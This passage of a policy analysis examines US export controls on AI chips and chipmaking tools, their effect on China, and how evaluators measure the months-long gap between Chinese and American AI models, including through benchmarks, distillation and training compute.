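Enforcement was then uncertain for well over a year. The foundry rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had said it would not enforce, so a foundry could conclude that it no longer had to comply. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member demanded that BIS enforce the foundry rule. BIS (2026) also extended the deadline for designers to apply for approval from April to 31 December 2026.

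In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the exemptions. Designers located in, or with a parent company in, China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, can no longer qualify by transistor count and must meet the first condition. Lee (2026), in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, describes the target as Chinese-funded front companies in South-East Asia that order chips with transistor counts just below the limit. Lee expects Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies to lose some business from small designers in the region.

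### Controls on chipmaking tools

Controls on chipmaking tools take the longest to enforce. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over illegal exports to China, the second-highest penalty BIS has ever imposed (BIS 2026). Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) lists 56 shipments to SMIC worth about $126 million, so the fine was the legal maximum of twice their value. Applied Materials (2026) attributes the violations to a misunderstanding of the rules.

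The shipments ran from November 2020 to July 2022. The settlement came 43 months after the last one, a longer delay than in any of the recent chip-smuggling cases. The penalty may deter other American suppliers, but it didn't remove the equipment from SMIC's factories, which can keep using it to make chips for years.

Foreign toolmakers are the larger gap. The MATCH Act, a chipmaking-equipment bill that supporters want to attach to the annual defence bill, would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American restrictions. If they refused, Washington could impose the restrictions on their companies itself, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Up to $9 billion of the Dutch company ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

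The bill's ban on servicing matters more for timing than its ban on sales. ASML has already delivered years' worth of DUV machines to China, and a sales ban leaves them running. But they need spare parts and skilled maintenance, so a servicing ban would reduce what SMIC can make with machines it already owns. Like the rule on rented chips, it would affect existing hardware as well as new supplies.

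On 30 November trade ministers from Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act, a U.S. chip export control bill, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state agency's summary of a Politico report. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls had no leakage. That may be true of illegal sales, but China's heaviest buying from ASML was legal. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch parliament warned the bill could undermine the technological lead it aims to protect.

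Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, which would raise transistor density without better lithography. It intends to use the technique in phone chips first and in Ascend chips in 2030. Most of the machines for bonding the layers are outside the export controls. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. Not all of those machines are for stacking logic, but if officials wait to restrict them until stacked AI chips appear, Chinese factories will already have the tools.

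### Whether the controls backfire

Chinese makers' share of China's AI server market rose from 5% or less in 2022 to 41% in 2025, a rise that opponents of the controls cite as evidence against them. Jensen Huang has since put Nvidia's share at zero. But the US and Chinese governments were both keeping Nvidia's chips out, and local makers' share can rise when a foreign supplier leaves, even if they produce no more than they otherwise would have. The 2025 share also includes chips made with TSMC dies and Korean memory, so it overstates how much Chinese industry had advanced.

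A better test compares the compute China gained with the compute it lost. Huang estimates that China is a $50 billion yearly market for Nvidia. At $40,000 for a Blackwell chip equivalent to 2.3 H100s, that would buy 2.9 million H100e a year, or 1.4 million if the market is half as large. Chinese chipmakers should produce about 1.1 million H100e in total in 2026, based on Huawei making about 80% of China's AI compute. Even if the controls had caused all of that production, China would have less compute than with open trade.

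The Chinese government is responsible for some of the lost imports if it would have limited Nvidia's sales even without American controls. It began discouraging purchases only in 2025, after Washington had repeatedly changed the rules, so the effects of the two governments' policies are hard to separate.

The controls did not cause all of the growth. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 Made in China 2025 plan aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials. Huawei released CANN in 2018, and SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips by the summer of 2022, before the October rules. The fund's three rounds raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. If the third had grown at the same rate as the second, it would have reached 300 billion. The remaining 44 billion, about an eighth of the third round, is a crude guess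 at what the controls added. It could be too low, because the United States had restricted Huawei before the second round.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), a New York Fed staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers were put on a US export control list with other American companies, before and after the listing. The affected suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers, including some that were not on the list, and did not replace them with customers at home or in friendly countries. Their combined market value fell by about $130 billion. They also borrowed less from banks, earned less and employed fewer people.

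This is good evidence of a cost to American companies but weaker evidence about technological leadership, because share prices measure expected profits and most of the listings in the study came before the AI boom. Nvidia lost most of its Chinese business but still grew fast enough to fund more research than before.

Han, Jiang and Mei's *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (2024) measured how often patents in each field cited the other country's patents. Fields in which the two countries had decoupled had more Chinese patents, but the Chinese firms in them were less productive and less valuable. Patents are a doubtful measure of progress, because Chinese local governments have long paid companies to file them. The study also covers the first two decades of this century, before the 2022 controls, and companies and governments can decouple for many reasons besides sanctions.

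A cleaner study would compare Chinese firms subject to American controls with similar firms that are not. Similar firms are hard to find because the US government tends to list the companies that the Chinese government considers strategic and subsidizes more heavily. A simple comparison would therefore attribute the effects of the subsidies to the controls.

The controls could most plausibly backfire in software. Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to make Ascend chips work, and every fault they find helps Huawei improve CANN, its software for those chips. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make CANN competitive, though it remains years behind. Such a gain would outweigh the lost imports in the long run, because thousands of engineers would have learned CANN and would keep using it even if Washington allowed Nvidia back.

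## Measurements of the gap between AI models

Evaluations published in 2026 put Chinese AI models two to eight months behind American ones. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from the choice of tests and dates. Even if evaluators agreed on a figure, it would not show what the controls had achieved.

### How evaluators date a gap

To measure a model gap, an evaluator gives many models the same tests, combines each model's results into one score, and finds how much earlier a rival model scored at least as high. Most evaluators compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. Since early 2025 this has been nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese and the best closed ones American.

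*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. A gap measured up to the present grows by a day every day until the trailing group releases a better model, so gaps measured on release dates are easier to compare.

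The date of measurement also affects Epoch AI's best-known figure. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. In the scores given in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, had 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). GLM-5.3 came out in August, according to the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), so it was only four or five months behind on its release date.

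Measuring the gap from the date a model first reached the follower's score also tends to understate it, because the best score rises in jumps. If the best closed model goes from 150 to 160 in June and an open one scores 151 in September, this method gives a gap of three months, although the open model is nearly a whole jump behind. Epoch AI reported in May that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, and by 8 points on its general index. That index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of average progress.

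Other figures give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence for a 6% shortfall in June, down from 9% in May, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3% in October. These percentages can't be converted into months unless we know how fast the frontier is rising on the same scale. They also shrink as both sides approach the maximum score on a test.

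### One model, four gaps

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier and performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.

CAISI's method comes from educational testing and treats models as students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

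1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

which is one-half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the right and wrong answers, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

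Other evaluators reached very different figures for the same model. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses another Artificial Analysis index, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports cybersecurity tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran itself.

| Tests | Gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Those DeepSeek chose to report | About 2 months |
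| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity only | 4–7 months (a range that also covers GLM-5.2) |
| CAISI, five fields | About 8 months |

One reason for the spread is that developers tune their models for public tests by training on similar questions or sometimes, by accident, on the questions themselves. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, they got 44% and 78%. The science questions have also become too easy to separate good models from better ones, so tuning does not explain all of the difference. But *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern more widely, with gaps of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

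CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls, so it has some interest in how large the measured gap is. But it committed to its tests before seeing any results, which DeepSeek had no reason to do.

The gap also varies by skill. In July 2026 Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5, then five weeks old, at front-end coding, which means building the visible parts of websites. A week later UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models in cybersecurity. Given 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs code in Chrome, the American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the American models reached step 28.5 on average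 and Kimi K3 reached step 17.

Moonshot had closed much of that gap by the autumn. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that Moonshot's October model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. AISI thinks the gap has "broadly held" since July, when it estimated four to seven months. Through most of 2025 its estimate was six to ten months.

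### The gap beside the controls

The table plots the gap since 2022, with one square for each month. The entries for January 2025, July 2026 and November 2026 are Raschka's. The others from December 2024 onward come from *How far behind is open-source AI?* The entry for 2023 is a minimum because by the end of that year no Chinese model had matched GPT-4, released in March, on independent tests.

| Date | Model | Gap in months | Controls |
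|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | – | – | First controls on AI chips |
| December 2023 | None level with GPT-4 | ■■■■■■■■■ over 9 | A800 and H800 restricted the month before |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | ■■■■■■■■■■ 9.8 | High-bandwidth memory restricted |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | ■■■■ 4.3 | Foundry rule |
| April 2025 | – | – | H20 sales halted for three months |
| January 2026 | – | – | H200 sales allowed case by case |
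| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | ■■ 2.2 | – |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | ■■■ 3.4 | – |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ■■■ 3.1 | – |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | ■■ 2.1 | Remote access restricted |

On these figures, the gap shrank while the controls grew tighter. Most of the decrease came in the few weeks between DeepSeek's V3 and R1. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Raschka's 130-day gap for R1 begins on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview. The technique needed little compute at first, so DeepSeek could adopt it before American companies had scaled it up. DeepSeek later reported using 512 H800s for R1's reasoning training.

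Some of the fall in the gap also comes from how people measured it. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o, which was then seven months old, whereas the table shows V3 as nearly ten months behind. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so by its measure the gap did not narrow. In January 2026, it separately calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

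### Unreleased models, copied answers and removed data

Raschka counts only models that the public can use. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Even a short delay before public release changes the measured gap. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, matched Claude Fable 5, which went on general sale on 9 June. Anthropic had given a model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations in April. Counting from April would make Ergo's gap eight months instead of six.

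Distillation makes a trailing developer look stronger than its own resources would allow. In its original form, a developer trains a small model to imitate the full output of a larger one. A rival without access to the larger model's internals can do something similar by sending it many questions and training on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

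Copying a model by training on its answers takes very little compute. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the total would be about 33 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. The answers are valuable because an American company has already paid for the training that makes them good. Copying therefore gives the copier some of the benefit of chips it could not buy.

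How much of the progress came from distillation is disputed. Anthropic favours strict controls and has commercial reasons to complain. DeepSeek has said it did not deliberately train V3 on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it used contained some of them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity. That would make sense if American safeguards block most requests for attack code, leaving few answers to copy.

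A developer that relies on distillation has to wait for a better model to appear, then collect its answers, train on them and test the result. That probably takes a few months, however many chips the developer owns. Heavy distillation would produce a steady gap of about three or four months, so a gap of that size is poor evidence of how much compute the developer has.

According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. That lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Tests of K3.1 Pro's hacking skills therefore understate what Moonshot could have built. Epoch AI's October estimate is unaffected because it came out a week before the model.

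### Training compute

The compute used in a training run is harder to tune than a test score, and developers that publish their models often reveal enough to calculate it. For each token in the training text, a model uses every active parameter (weight) in about two operations to make its prediction and four more to work out the correction:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations |
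|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, American) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1 on SemiAnalysis' composite and used less than a tenth of the compute. Much of the reduction came from its mixture-of-experts design, which divides the model's 671 billion parameters into specialised groups and uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek also used 8-bit numbers to speed up much of the arithmetic, and wrote its own low-level code to manage traffic over the H800's slowed links.

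The widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for DeepSeek's V3 is the cost of renting its H800s for the final training run, at two dollars an hour each. It leaves out failed experiments, salaries and the cost of owning the chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued at the time that V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older and that its cost was roughly in line with the normal fall in prices. He wanted stricter controls, but his estimate of the gap agrees with the independent measurements.

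DeepSeek still needs more chips despite its gains in efficiency. By these figures, its largest training run grew 2.8-fold in the 16 months from V3 to V4 Pro, or about 2.2-fold a year, while frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year. By Epoch AI's estimate, xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, more than 160 times as many as Kimi K2, which came out in the same month. This ratio is somewhat too high because the formula leaves out reasoning training, which made up a large part of Grok 4's total. In January 2025, Epoch AI found that training runs for the largest Chinese models were growing threefold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest models elsewhere.

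The national totals are less lopsided than the single runs. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If every developer had a share of its country's compute in that proportion, the gap in capability would be

ln(72 ÷ 10) ÷ ln(g × e) years

where g is the yearly growth in the compute of frontier runs (3.3 to 5) and e is the yearly gain from better algorithms (3 to 60). The result is between four and ten months. Treating rented chips abroad as Chinese shortens it by a month or two. So a sevenfold disadvantage in compute would be enough to produce a gap of the size that CAISI and AISI measure, and a gap of a few months doesn't show that compute is unimportant.

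### What Chinese developers say about chips

When Chinese developers name the chips they train on, they often name the H800, which has been restricted since late 2023. MiniMax used 512 of them for its M1 reasoning model in 2025. That November, Moonshot's staff told Reddit users that they were still training on H800s, that these were worse than what American companies had, and that they were getting as much as they could out of each one. Zhipu says it trained GLM-5 on Chinese chips. Developers have no reason to name smuggled chips. In February 2026, an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China.

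Chinese developers complained of a shortage of compute long before the November 2026 rule. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He thought Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their methods and data were weaker. DeepSeek's report on V3.2, published at the end of 2025, attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to a smaller training run. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI put huge amounts of compute into research on its next generation of models, while his team used most of its compute to serve customers. He gave Chinese companies a 20% chance or less of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years.

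Liang's and Tencent's accounts of a chip shortage are probably not exaggerated, although executives can have reasons to exaggerate one, such as winning subsidies or excusing a weak model. Liang was speaking before V3 had made DeepSeek famous. Tencent told investors in late 2025 that it would spend less on equipment than planned because it could not get enough AI chips, and companies seldom tell shareholders such things without cause.

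Developers have also limited their services. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from software customers for almost three weeks because its servers were full. In January 2026 Zhipu cut daily sales of its coding subscription by 80%. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, it said that a shortage of high-end compute severely limited how many requests the model could handle, and that prices should fall once Huawei's new systems arrived in quantity.

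Rationing by itself is weak evidence, since American companies with far more chips do it too. OpenAI delayed GPT-4.5 for its cheaper subscriptions in early 2025 because it had run out of chips, and Anthropic set weekly limits on Claude that August. Lin's account is stronger evidence because his team was giving up research to serve its customers, while American companies were rationing customers as they built larger models.

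DeepSeek's releases provide some evidence of delay. The company took seven months to go from V2 to V3 and 16 more to reach V4. Between V3 and V4, it released improved versions of V3 instead of training a new model from scratch, and its attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips failed. Other Chinese developers did not slow down. Zhipu, for example, published GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Chip scarcity therefore seems to have affected the size of training runs more than the number of releases.

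### What a small gap may mean

The best argument that the controls have failed is the record since 2024. The gap on public tests has not widened in four years of controls, and it may have narrowed. A small gap would be expected if the controls had failed, because Chinese developers would then have about as much compute as under free trade. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who follows open models closely, expressed surprise that the American lead in compute had not produced a wider margin, in a discussion that includes his *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026).

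Chinese developers train much smaller models than the American leaders, their training runs have grown more slowly, and they say a lack of chips is the reason. This contradicts the idea that enough compute got through the controls. The controls could still have failed at their purpose, because copying and better algorithms kept Chinese models close to American ones.

Another possibility is that compute was not yet the limit, because the H800s bought in 2023 were enough for V3 and R1, and the lag from existing stock hid the effect of the controls. This explanation fits 2023 and 2024 well but 2026 less well. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba had all reported shortages by the beginning of 2026, yet the gap on public tests stayed at two to four months.

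Chinese models might also have caught up completely without the controls. China has many good researchers and large, well-funded companies, and American companies with free access to chips have trailed too. Ergo was almost six months behind when Amazon published it, compared with two months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Google needed about six weeks to match Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, and Moonshot needed about seven and a half to match it on Raschka's, counting from the day it launched the model. If a company short of chips can come that close to Google, it might have drawn level with more of them. This explanation is the hardest to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. It is also compatible with the others, because the controls could have kept China from parity in 2024 while the worst of the shortage was still to come.

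The explanations predict different things for the next two years. If the controls have failed, the gap should stay at two to four months or disappear. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an easily checked version of that forecast. It compares models by the longest task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Open models were about 4.4 months behind in September 2026, but their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. Mozilla promotes open software, and each trend is based on a few models.

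If compute is only now becoming the limit, the gap should widen. If Chinese training runs keep growing 2.2-fold a year, frontier runs grow fivefold, and both sides gain equally from better algorithms, the gap would grow by 1.7 to 3.6 months a year. A gap of three months today would then reach six to ten months by the end of 2028. The widening should appear first on private tests and long tasks, and Chinese developers will probably go longer between new base models. Lambert expects closed developers to pull ahead where they can train directly on user feedback, which would also favour developers with the chips to serve more users.

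If export controls are the only thing keeping China from parity, the gap should hold steady while they last and close when they loosen. This could be tested if Beijing let the roughly 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong into the mainland, but by the same arithmetic they would shorten the gap by only about a month, which is less than the difference between two evaluators' estimates for the same model. The loss of rented chips in February 2027 would lengthen the gap by at most two or three months. Neither event is likely to show up clearly in any single model's scores.

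Changes in what American companies release could outweigh all of these effects. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If the companies do, the gap between public models will shrink even if Chinese progress stalls, and distillation will become harder because there will be fewer new answers to copy. CAISI and AISI can sometimes test models that the public cannot use, so their estimates would then be more reliable than any based on public scores.
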